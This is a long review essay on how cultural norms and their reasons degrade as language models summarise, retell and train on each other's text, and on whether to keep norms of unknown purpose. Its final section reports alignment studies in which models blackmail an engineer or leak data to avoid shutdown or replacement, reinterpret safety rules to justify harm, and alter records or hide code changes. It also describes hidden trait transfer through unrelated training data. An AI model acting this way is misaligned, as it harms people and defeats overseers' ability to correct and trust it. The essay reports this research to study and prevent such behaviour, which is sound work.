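Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT the stories from five earlier transmission chain studies of people. They had it summarise each story, then summarise its own summary, for three steps in all. ChatGPT tended to keep the same kinds of detail as people. It kept stereotypical details more often than unstereotypical ones by about 6 percentage points, negative over positive ones by 12, and social over non-social ones by 32. It kept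 threats, such as a running shoe whose strap can sprain an ankle, more often than other statements by 52 points. A taboo that people say protects babies from harm might therefore survive summarising better than a rule about dividing meat. Most of the change came with the first summary.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models. They told the models to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it, and measured its toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. They were looking for attractors, the forms that cultural attraction theory expects retellings to drift towards. For each property, they fitted a line that predicts a text's score at the end of a chain from its score at the start:

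final = *I* + *s* × initial

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain brings every text closer to the attractor, which is at *I*/(1 − *s*) and has a strength of 1 − *s*. With *I* = 4 and *s* = 0.2, the attractor is at 5 and has a strength of 0.8. A text that starts at 10 ends the first chain at 6 and would end a second at 5.2.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor, a value toward which the texts drifted over repeated steps, for every combination of model, task and property. Attraction was weakest when models rephrased a text and strongest when they continued it freely. A model that writes a new children's story about sharing may therefore change the norm more than one that paraphrases a description of it. The first step also did not reliably predict later results. When taking inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B wrote less toxic versions than Llama 3 8B at the first step, but after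 nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

### What drops out first

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tracked the content of texts more closely as Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash passed them through chains of 100 steps. At each step, the model saw only the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran each chain 100 times.

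| Starting text | What they measured | At the start | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| News story about libraries | Details present, out of 26 | 26 | 8.8 |
| Debate about data privacy | Viewpoints present, out of 3 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Debate about data privacy | Texts that acknowledge trade-offs | 100% | 59% |
| Debate about data privacy | Instructional phrases per 100 words | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Angry post about leaving a job | Texts still classed as angry | 100% | 94% |
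| Disgusted post about leaving a job | Texts still classed as disgusted | 100% | 4% |

In the news story, the city's name survived in every chain, while hedges, such as saying the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step. Ghafouri and Ferrara infer that tentative claims turn into firm ones, but the story contained only two hedges and one place name. Claims it attributed to people, such as a councilman's view that the timeline was unrealistic, disappeared as fast as the hedges.

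A separate experiment on certainty is more convincing. It used ten texts about artificial sweeteners that had the same content but ranged in wording from very tentative to absolutely certain. The texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, and all ended near 4.4. If norms change in the same way, a strict prohibition and a mild preference could end up as similar-sounding advice, and readers would lose a clue to which one the group enforces.

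The privacy debate comes closest to showing what happens to reasons. The original described three views without recommending any. By the end, the texts contained nearly three times as many phrases like "it is important to", while two fifths of them no longer mentioned that every option has a cost. (The count of viewpoints may exaggerate the loss, because a viewpoint counted as present only if at least two of its keywords remained.)

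An argument can also lose more of its content when it appears with others. In a text about zoning, the argument that denser housing reduces emissions kept 34% of its content when it appeared alone, but only 14% alongside three others. Across two debates, the arguments that people usually find more persuasive kept 25% of their content, while the others kept 14%. This could be a problem for norms with hidden functions, because the reason people find persuasive may not be the one that explains why the norm lasted.

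The near-disappearance of disgust might matter too, since groups uphold norms partly by expressing disapproval. However, the model that classified the posts had to choose among anger, anxiety, disgust, joy and hope, with no neutral option. A bland message about a new job in Seattle would probably count as hope, and 61% of the disgusted posts were eventually classified that way. Anger, which also expresses disapproval, mostly persisted until a model rewrote the text for a human reader, when the share of angry posts fell from 94% to 59%.

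### Whether the rule outlasts its reasons

None of Ghafouri and Ferrara's texts stated a norm together with its exceptions and purpose, so their results only suggest that a rule would outlast its reasons. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) provides similar evidence from single summaries. The study compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original papers or abstracts, checking whether the summaries dropped a quantity or a limit on who was studied, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Applied to a norm, these changes would turn "most women in three villages avoided shark while pregnant" into "pregnant women avoid shark" and then "pregnant women should avoid shark".

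Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. Prompting the model to avoid inaccuracies raised the number to 80. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in models' summaries of medical articles than in human experts' summaries. Claude models broadened conclusions the least, so the loss isn't inevitable.

Agents on long tasks often replace their earlier context with a summary to save space, and sometimes the rule itself is lost. In *Governance Decay* (2026), models never broke a safety rule when the summary kept it, but broke it 38% of the time when the summary left it out. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) notes that such losses are easy to miss because the agent carries on with its task. A model that writes a summary in order to continue a task may treat a rule about how to do it as a detail and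 leave it out.

To test this, researchers could pass a paragraph about meat sharing from model to model. The paragraph would contain the rule, an exception for small game, and the reason for the rule, which is that large carcasses spoil. Researchers could count how often each part survives and vary the order of the parts, since models may favour whatever comes first. They could also give each version to a new model and ask what a camp with freezers should do. This would show when the text no longer has enough information to apply the norm sensibly, which may happen well before the rule disappears.

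### Summaries that change the values

A chain can also replace one value with another. In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model whose training text was 93% English, to summarise texts from several countries. Many of the texts expressed values at odds with majority opinion in the United States. Part of an Australian law restricting firearms became a warning about the loss of liberty, and Angela Merkel's 2015 speech in favour of admitting refugees became an argument for limiting immigration. The team ran each test three to five times, and almost every batch contained at least one summary that changed the text's values.

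*Measuring the Machine* (2026), which returns to this work, concludes that GPT-3 "reweighted the moral logic" of a text instead of just misreading it. The evidence for this is weak. If researchers choose texts because they oppose American opinion, even random errors will often make the summaries look more American. Some errors did not obviously reflect any country's values, as when GPT-3 summarized a passage by Simone de Beauvoir as a call to rape. Johnson and colleagues judged the changes themselves, and the summaries of some texts, including a speech by the founder of the #MeToo movement, kept the original values. They noticed that texts by American authors changed less, which supports their explanation, but they did not measure the difference.

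Current models summarise far better, but they still understate how much norms differ between societies, so a milder version of the same drift is plausible.

### Training on other models' text

In the experiments so far, the models stayed the same while the text changed. When developers train new models on text that older models wrote, the losses can become part of the new models.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested two small models over ten generations, each time training a fresh copy of the original model on 50,000 passages from the previous generation. They then measured the variety of sentence constructions. For Llama 2 7B, the rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of their original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted about four generations on average,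 while basic sentence patterns lasted nearly nine.

Rare exceptions to a norm face a similar risk to these forms of language. Suppose five passages in 50,000 mention that a sharing rule also covers a huge find of honey, and each new model mentions honey as often, on average, as its training text did. By chance, one generation might mention it three times and the next only once. Once the number reaches zero, later models can't learn the exception from the chain. The chance of this happening within ten generations is about 42%, but it is practically nil for an exception that starts with 100 mentions. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the original human text in the training data, and Guo and colleagues cite work in which this prevented collapse.

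Models can also pass on traits through text that doesn't mention them. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After training on those sequences, a second model named owls as its favourite animal much more often. They called this effect subliminal learning, and it generally occurred only when both models had started from the same base model. Such models start with the same parameters, so training one to imitate the other's output can also make them alike in unrelated ways. A tendency to excuse free riders might spread this way through training data about arithmetic, and nobody reviewing the text for bad norms would find it.

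### From models back to people

People who read the text at the end of a chain may not realise what they have missed. Ghafouri and Ferrara showed about 200 people either an original text or a version that had gone through 100 steps and a final rewrite for human readers. Readers of the library story answered 81% of factual questions correctly with the original and 42% with the rewritten version. They sensed that the rewritten version gave them too little information. But readers of the texts about sweeteners found the rewritten versions more credible than the originals, by 0.6 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale.

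Talking with a model can also change how people judge right and wrong. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from overall consequences. Afterwards, the group that heard arguments from rules scored 0.90 standard deviations higher than the other group on following rules, and the group that heard arguments from consequences scored 0.98 higher on weighing consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

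The participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers, and no group talked to an ordinary chatbot for comparison. Still, the result suggests that people who learn from a model to judge norms by their visible consequences may give up norms whose benefits are hard to see, such as the Fijian fish taboos.

Models may also make culture more uniform. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) cites a comparison of news writing in which people used a more varied vocabulary than every family of models tested. The comparison doesn't show that people who use models start to write more alike. According to the paper, models could either reinforce conformity or add novelty.

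Brinkmann and colleagues argued in 2023 that machines now generate, transmit and select cultural variants. For example, a model might invent a rule for flatmates, summarise an old one, or help decide which of the two people see. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes this argument as extending the study of cultural evolution to "machine culture". *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that recommender systems change the networks through which people learn from one another.

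Machines can contribute useful practices too. Brinkmann (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, reports that human populations can keep strategies that a machine discovered if, among other conditions, people can learn the strategy and recognise that it works better. A norm with a hidden function does not meet the second of these conditions, because people cannot see its benefit.

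### What selects among norms

When a camp's sharing rule passes through a chain of models, a version of it survives because users like it, it earns reward in post-training, or other models and websites repeat it. Whether the camp goes hungry has no direct effect on which version survives.

Some of the experiments above show that the method of selection matters. Perez and colleagues found signs that post-training strengthened the pull towards inoffensive text, perhaps because raters agree about toxicity. Guo and colleagues tried keeping only 70% of each generation's passages. Choosing them at random did nothing to preserve the systematic link between sentence structure and meaning, but choosing those that scored best on tests of that link, such as answering questions from the text, did preserve it.

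Selection by user approval can act faster than conflict between groups, which may take centuries to spread a norm. Suppose 90% of the accounts of a norm include its conditions and 10% leave them out. Users prefer the shorter accounts 60% of the time, and each round of training shifts the odds toward those accounts by the same 60:40 ratio. After ten rounds, only about 13% of accounts still include the conditions.

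User approval sometimes reflects whether a norm serves its function. If a model left out the steps that prevent immediate poisoning from bitter manioc, people would fall ill and complain, but they might never connect slower poisoning with the model's advice. Approval should therefore help preserve functions with quick, obvious effects, which people could often have worked out for themselves, but do little to preserve those with delayed or scattered effects, which are the hardest to discover without cultural selection.

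Groups that follow a model's advice may still prosper or fail, and others may still copy the successful ones. But if every group gets its sharing rule from the same model, the groups will barely differ in that rule, so selection between them can do little to replace it, even if it is bad for all of them. Nobody has measured how much models have made groups' norms more alike, but the effect is probably small for norms that people still learn mainly from their families and neighbours.

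## Deciding whether to keep a norm whose purpose is unknown

When competition between groups no longer eliminates bad norms, people have to decide which norms to keep, and some of them will ask a language model for advice. The decision is hardest when a norm is inconvenient and nobody knows what it is for.

### The fence and the bank

The best-known advice on this question comes from *The Thing* (1929), in which the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagines a fence across a road. One reformer says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A more intelligent reformer tells him to go away and think, and says he may let him destroy the fence once he can explain its use.

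It is more sensible to read this as requiring the reformer to find out why somebody put the fence there. Taken literally, it would make a useless fence permanent, because nobody could ever report its use. Somebody had a reason for building the fence, but there may be no such reason for a norm that spread because people copied their more successful neighbours.

Edmund Burke had already defended tradition on broader grounds in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), where he accused the revolutionaries of behaving as if they had to start society from nothing. He thought each person's "private stock of reason" was small, and that people would do better to draw on the "general bank and capital" of nations and ages.

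The economist Friedrich Hayek argues in *Freedom, Reason, and Tradition*, a chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), that people try things, imitate whatever succeeds, and end up with institutions that serve them whether or not they know why. He quotes the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, who thought it reasonable to obey a law even when the particular reason for it was not apparent. He also quotes the Roman jurist Neratius, who went further and warned lawyers not to look for the reasons behind institutions, since doing so would overturn much that was settled.

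Henrich makes a stronger claim in a passage reproduced in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, a teaching essay on his book. He thinks some practices are too complex for any individual or group to work out in one lifetime. Understanding a practice might sometimes even ruin it. Naskapi hunters in Labrador chose where to look for caribou by heating a shoulder blade over coals and reading the cracks as a map. If caribou avoid places where they have met hunters, the hunters do best to choose at random, which people find difficult. The cracks were probably close to random. Hunters who learned that the cracks did not show where the caribou were would probably have gone back to following their hunches, unless someone had also persuaded them to use another random method, such as rolling dice.

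In *Due Process Traditionalism*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein questions how much wisdom traditions contain, since people who took part in a tradition may never have accepted any relevant proposition about it. If ten thousand villagers keep a taboo because their mothers did, they haven't made ten thousand judgements in its favour. Hayek's argument can still hold, because selective copying can preserve useful practices without anyone judging them. But the argument then depends on whether people copied those who fared better, which is often unknown.

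### Weighing the two mistakes

A reformer can make two mistakes, which are to remove a norm that was doing something important and to keep one that does nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the norm has a hidden function people still need, *L* the loss if such a norm goes, and *C* the cost of keeping a useless one. Removing the norm makes sense only if

(1 − *p*)*C* > *pL*

Suppose *p* is 0.1, *L* is 100 and *C* is 5. Removing the norm gains 4.5 on average (0.9 × 5) and loses 10 (0.1 × 100), so the reformer should keep it, even though it is probably useless. If *C* were 12, the average gain would be 10.8 and removal would be the better choice.

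Under the same rule, the reformer should remove the norm if *p* is below *C*/(*C* + *L*), which is about 4.8% in the first example. People who disagree about *p* can still agree on what to do if their estimates fall on the same side of this threshold.

Maize shows how large *L* can be. Europeans who adopted the crop ignored the Mexican practice of soaking it in an alkaline solution. Slate Star Codex's review of Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* cites official statistics that about three million Americans developed vitamin deficiencies as a result and up to 100,000 died. Scientists did not identify the vitamins involved until 1937. Soaking maize is a small chore, so even a slight chance that it mattered would have justified keeping the practice.

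However, the rule can justify keeping any norm if someone imagines a large enough disaster. Raising *L* from 100 to 10,000 lowers the threshold to 0.05%. The rule also leaves out any hidden harm a norm may do. If a norm is as likely to be doing 100 units of unnoticed harm as 100 units of unnoticed good, the two cancel out, and the reformer can decide based on the visible harm.

*p* is also a guess, because nobody has measured what share of surviving norms have hidden functions. Punishment can sustain a useless norm indefinitely, so a norm's age alone shouldn't raise the estimate much. A close fit between the norm's details and a real danger should raise it more.

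### Investigating first, or trying life without it

The reformer can also look for more evidence. An investigation that was always right would let him remove the norm only if it was useless. In the first example, he would gain 5 nine times out of ten, so the investigation would be worth up to 4.5 to him.

Real investigators make mistakes. Suppose an ethnographer finds the function of 80% of functional norms but also reports a function for 20% of useless ones. Out of 100 norms like this one, she would find no function for 72 useless norms and 2 functional ones. Removing all 74 saves 360 and loses 200, a net gain of 160, or 1.6 for each of the 100 norms. If she found only 60% of real functions, she would miss 4 functional norms, and removing every norm for which she found no function would lose 400 and save only 360. The reformer would then keep the norm whatever she reported, so he would gain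 nothing by asking her.

A reversible trial may be better. Suppose a community suspends the norm and, if the norm has a function, notices the harm after losing 10 and restores the norm. On average, the trial saves 4.5 and loses 1, a gain of 3.5. But people may not notice the harm, and then they lose the full 100. With these numbers, a trial is better than keeping the norm only if people would notice the harm more than 61% of the time.

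Rare or delayed harms are easy to miss. The Fijian fish taboos may prevent about two poisonings per 100 pregnancies. If a village with ten pregnancies a year suspended the taboos, it would have one extra poisoning every five years on average, and the villagers would probably conclude that the taboos did nothing. A trial of shorter manioc processing could also be misleading, if Henrich is right that the resulting illness takes years to appear.

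Some suspensions are also hard to reverse. If people follow a norm because most others do, a trial that reduces its followers to a minority can cause it to collapse, even if leaders later try to reinstate it. Suspending the norm in only a few villages is safer, because the others continue to follow it and provide a comparison. A model that advised every village to drop the norm in the same year would remove both advantages.

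### When a model can always name a use

Chesterton's condition is partly a test of the reformer, since someone who can explain the fence well has probably studied it. Suppose a local historian can name a purpose for 70% of functional norms and only 10% of useless ones. If she names a purpose, the chance that the norm has a function rises from 10% to 44%. If she can't, it falls to 3.6%, which is below the 4.8% threshold, so the reformer should keep the norm only if she names a purpose.

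Now suppose a language model offers a plausible purpose for 95% of functional norms and 90% of useless ones. When it offers one, the chance that the norm has a function becomes

(0.1 × 0.95)/(0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.90) ≈ 0.105

When the model offers none, the chance falls to 5.3%, which is still above the threshold. The reformer should keep the norm in both cases, so the model's answer doesn't change the decision. These rates are hypothetical, but a test with invented customs could measure real ones.

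Chesterton argued that no one should remove a fence before learning why it was built. Language models' fluent explanations weaken this test, because a reformer can get a purpose for a norm in seconds without thinking about it, and a defender can find a use for every norm and never allow one to be dropped. A model's refusal to help someone break a rule is also weak evidence that the rule should be kept, since models refuse most such requests even when the rule is plainly defective.

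A model can be more useful if it suggests testable predictions. Suppose it proposes that a taboo on eating a certain root in spring prevents poisoning. The root should then be more toxic in spring, and neighbouring peoples who eat it in spring should fall ill more often. If predictions like these come true for 60% of functional norms and 15% of useless ones, a confirmed prediction raises the probability that the norm has a function from 10% to 31%. Almost all of this evidence comes from testing the root, but the model may have suggested a test that nobody had considered.

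### Attachment to the way things are

Caution about removing norms can also be a bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one of which had much more reliable service. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the group with reliable service and 58% of the group with unreliable service preferred what they already had. In each group, about 6% preferred what the other group had.

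Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. If someone opposes both increasing and reducing a quantity, they need to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it, since few levels can be. For example, a village might fine people 10 coins for missing communal work, and its elders might oppose changing the fine to either 12 or 8. They may have a good reason, but if they can't give one, they may prefer 10 only because it is the current fine.

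A second version of the test addresses the objection that change itself is disruptive. Suppose prices rise by a fifth and the village raises the fine to 12 coins to preserve its value. Years later, prices fall back. If the elders see no need to cut the fine back to 10, they are accepting a stiffer penalty than the one they used to defend. This suggests that they had no good reason to oppose a stiffer fine before, though they may just prefer to do nothing.

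Bostrom and Ord developed the reversal test for debates about enhancing human intelligence, which can go up or down. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they recognise. For a norm that can only be kept or dropped, the nearest equivalent is to ask people who want to keep it whether they would introduce it if they didn't already have it. They can reasonably say no and still want to keep it, because a norm that generations have lived with might have a 10% chance of a hidden function, while a newly invented rule might have a 1% chance.

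That answer assumes that selection has improved the norm. Bostrom and Ord consider the same defence of human biology and give four reasons to doubt it, all of which carry over to norms:

- Conditions change. A taste for sugar helped people when food was scarce, but now it harms many of them. Freezers might do the same to a strict rule about sharing meat.
- Old constraints disappear. A larger brain used to cost more energy than people could spare. Similarly, a norm that people had to memorise could have few exceptions, but a written one can have many.
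- Selection may never have found the best solution, especially if the steps towards it were harmful. A family that gave up foot binding alone, for example, hurt its daughter's prospects.
- Whatever helps a trait or norm to spread may not make people's lives better. Bridewealth customs that lead to larger armies can spread without making anyone happier.

When conditions change, a norm may still be worth keeping because it has acquired a new use. Hayek cites Alexander Macbeath's remark that an institution's function at a given time may differ from the one it was established to serve. A reformer who shows that a norm's original reason no longer applies still has to check what would happen if the norm were dropped.

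### Norms that serve the powerful

The decision rule adds up harms and benefits without regard to who receives them. Suppose a village bars women from speaking at meetings, which keeps the best land in the hands of a few men. The ban harms the women, and the men would lose out if it were lifted. If the men also estimate *p* and *L*, their estimates will probably favour keeping the ban. Burke's examples illustrate this danger, since he praised his countrymen for their reverence towards priests and respect for the nobility.

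*Defending Burkeanism*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, replies that traditions are valuable because people have criticised and revised them over time. It concedes that a practice deserves little deference if authorities impose it and protect it from criticism. A reformer can therefore investigate whether the people a norm burdened were able to change it or leave. If they were not, its survival mainly shows that it suited those in charge. Serving the powerful could still be the norm's function, but that gives nobody else a reason to keep it.

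### When an explanation undermines a value

Learning where a norm came from can even weaken the case for it. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that if natural selection shaped a value without regard to whether it was correct, people have lost their grounds for believing in it. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) imagine a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave them a pill designed to make them believe it. The belief could still be true, but the person is no longer justified in holding it.

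Some philosophers argue that we should doubt particular values, such as retribution or favouring one's own species, because of how they arose through biological evolution. Others make this argument against morality as a whole. Critics reply that the same reasoning would undermine beliefs that nobody wants to give up. The argument also applies to cultural selection. If a norm spread because it helped one people conquer another, its success is no evidence that it is just.

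A norm can be useful even if the beliefs behind it are unjustified. If the Fijian taboo on eating shark protects babies, that is a good reason to keep it, however it arose. Someone who discovers a norm's function must therefore still ask whether its effect is worth having and whether there is a fairer way to get it.

Dale and Saad focus mainly on AI systems that might change their values after encountering debunking arguments. They doubt that developers could train a highly capable system to ignore all such arguments, and they think training it to accept them all would soon give it the wrong values. For example, a system that had learned to reject favouritism towards one's own group might go on to reject the special importance of friends and family. Dale and Saad also note that sophisticated agents can easily generate these arguments. A model that can find a use for any norm can probably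 also find a discreditable origin for it, so its debunking arguments need independent evidence as much as its defences do.

### Whether modern culture has drifted

In *Our Big Oops*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that modern societies have been losing useful norms on a large scale. He says cultural selection needs plenty of variety and strong pressure, relative to how fast cultures and their surroundings change. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, and war, famine or disease often destroyed those with bad norms. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones and then, in his view, into a single worldwide elite culture. Cultures now rarely die, while the world economy doubles in less than twenty years and activists change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

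Hanson accepts that technology and business practices are still improving, because individuals and firms can easily try new ones. He worries about norms that people can't easily change on their own. These may change at random or slip back towards habits that culture had suppressed, such as laziness and selfishness. His main example is falling fertility. He expects the world's population to shrink and innovation to stop. He then expects small religious groups such as the Amish, whose numbers have been doubling every twenty years, to take over within a few centuries.

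That projection depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. Over three centuries, a group that doubled every twenty years would grow by a factor of about 33,000, but one that doubled every forty years would grow by a factor of only about 180.

*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by someone who interviewed Hanson, accepts much of his diagnosis but doubts his forecast. Hanson relies on economic models that link innovation to population, but the economist Charles Jones, who built one of them, says its results are not a forecast. Boyd, the dual-inheritance theorist, thinks scientific institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. The essay also suggests that AI could compensate for a shrinking population, and the recent pace of AI progress strengthens this point. But AI could sustain innovation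 without restoring selection among norms, and the essay warns that it might worsen cultural drift.

Another critic asks who should regard drift as a problem. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, selection would be working normally if the Amish replaced a culture that had too few children. Hanson answered that people value things about their culture that would disappear with it, and that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to stop Christian culture from replacing it. His case therefore depends on what people value, and they may value some of the drift. Hanson himself suggests that a return to forager habits may have brought more leisure and democracy, and less war.

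Hanson's argument also works only if good norms came mainly from selection between groups. If people usually repair failing rules themselves, as the fishermen of Alanya did, weaker selection matters mainly for norms with slow or scattered benefits. Those are also the norms a reformer is most likely to remove by mistake.

Even if Hanson is right, communities shouldn't necessarily bring back the norms they have lost. Restoring a norm has its own cost, *T*, because people have to relearn it and rearrange their lives around it. It is worthwhile only if

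*pL* − (1 − *p*)*C* > *T*

With the original numbers, the left side is 5.5. If *T* is 8, a community that still has the norm should keep it, but a neighbouring community that dropped it long ago should not bring it back. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of reason for keeping the status quo. They think few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, but that the United States might still lose more by switching than it would gain.

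## Training a model on reasons as well as rules

People who decide to keep a norm have to teach it to others, now including language models. A developer who wants a model to preserve the functions of norms can train it on rules or on ratings of its conduct, with or without explaining the reasons for the rules. The developer can also let the model learn norms from the community it works in, or test different norms on groups of agents and keep the ones that work.

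### Rules and ratings

Giving the model rules, or rewarding whatever raters approve of, takes the least work and is easy to check. OpenAI, for example, measures how well its models follow the Model Spec, its public description of how they should behave. An automated grader scores each reply from 1 to 7, using the Spec, the conversation and a rubric for that prompt. OpenAI tests each rubric on sample replies that people have labelled compliant or noncompliant.

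In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The model improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas it was trained in.

But a model can also learn to behave well only in the situations it was trained on. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used honeypots, fictional situations that tempt an AI agent to do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a very similar temptation. This only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with a preference model, which predicts what human raters would like, was even less effective.

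A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also trained on scenarios of this kind and almost stopped blackmailing people. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on these scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI explain their rules

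Anthropic used to train Claude on a simple list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. Nolan (2026) reports that the company now wants to teach Claude why it should act in certain ways. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the company generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it keeps. It wants Claude to understand its situation so well "that it could construct any rules we might come up with itself". Anthropic also explains the few things Claude must never do, hoping Claude will agree.

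In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany describes Claude's constitution as mostly broad standards, not clear-cut rules. "Drive at a safe speed" is a standard, and "stay below 50 km/h" is a rule. The standard still works in thick fog, but it is harder to check whether a driver has followed it.

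OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it did this because models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing new training methods to teach the values and admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

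In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the five values are still rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character. The new Spec warns against both following instructions only literally and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a camp's leader asked for help announcing the end of meat sharing, a model following this guidance would point out what could happen in a bad month, then leave the decision to the camp.

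Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. For the rule against shoes indoors, the obvious cases would be dirty boots and clean bare feet.

### Experiments that add reasons to rules

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tests whether explaining rules works better than making them more detailed. It compares three specifications with the same five rules. One only states the rules, another also explains the values behind them, and a third splits them into many subrules. The second and third are the same length, so length can't explain a difference between them.

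After pretraining, two Qwen models were each trained on synthetic documents about one of these specifications, then on example conversations. The test put each model in charge of a company's email, where it encountered information that the company might replace it. The model could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. This scenario was very unlike the short conversations used in training.

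Both the explanations and the subrules reduced misbehaviour, but the explanations did more to stop the models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5's rate of reinterpretation was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. Qwen3's rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

Li and colleagues also showed how much a stated reason can affect what a model learns from the same examples. They first trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents explaining an assistant's cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed those preferences. Afterward, the copy trained on the affordability explanation preferred affordable art, transport and fashion,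 while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

A developer could resolve the ambiguity between "share meat" and "share food that comes in large, unpredictable amounts" by telling the model that the norm is about unpredictability. But the cheese preferences had no true explanation, and each model still generalised from the explanation it was given. A developer who is wrong about a norm's function could therefore mislead a model just as effectively.

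Kutasov and colleagues also tried adding reasons by generating new transcripts in which the assistant was more likely to discuss its ethics and values as it resisted temptation. Training on these reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, compared with 15% for the earlier transcripts. This comparison isolates the effect of reasons less well than Li and colleagues' does, because the instructions used to generate the new transcripts also called for openness and strong opposition to deception. The replies may therefore have differed in attitude as well as in reasons.

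In a third set of transcripts, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI, and the assistant advised users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight. Training on about 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, as much as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts had. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

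### Learning the reasons without acting on them

Reasons may have little effect unless the model is also trained on examples of conduct. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, training on both text about a specification and examples reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other, much more than training on either alone.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a more discouraging result. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents that described AIs making good choices and explained why they rejected the alternative. A second model read about AIs that chose badly, and a third read neither. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The model that had read about good choices did best on multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, but the three models did not differ significantly on average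 when they had to act as agents.

OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so its models were never trained to act as their documents described, which may explain why they did worse than Li and colleagues' models. But Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, followed by fairly general chat training. Their documents discussed Claude itself, while OpenAI's described fictional systems, but nobody has tested whether this explains the different results.

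Kutasov and colleagues worried that their models might only be memorising the constitution. Models that recalled it better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than the words. However, the models gave different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what they themselves think, as did Claude Opus 4.5. A person can likewise describe their elders' views accurately without sharing them.

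The advantage of reasons may also shrink with more training. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 on up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, it almost stopped misbehaving with or without the specification, so the test was too easy to show any remaining difference. Harder tests are still needed, since later Anthropic work found agents altering records and hiding a code change in simulated workplaces.

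### Functions that nobody can write down

In all these experiments, the people who wrote the reasons knew what they wanted the rules to achieve. Nobody could have written such reasons for the Fijian fish taboos before scientists understood the toxins.

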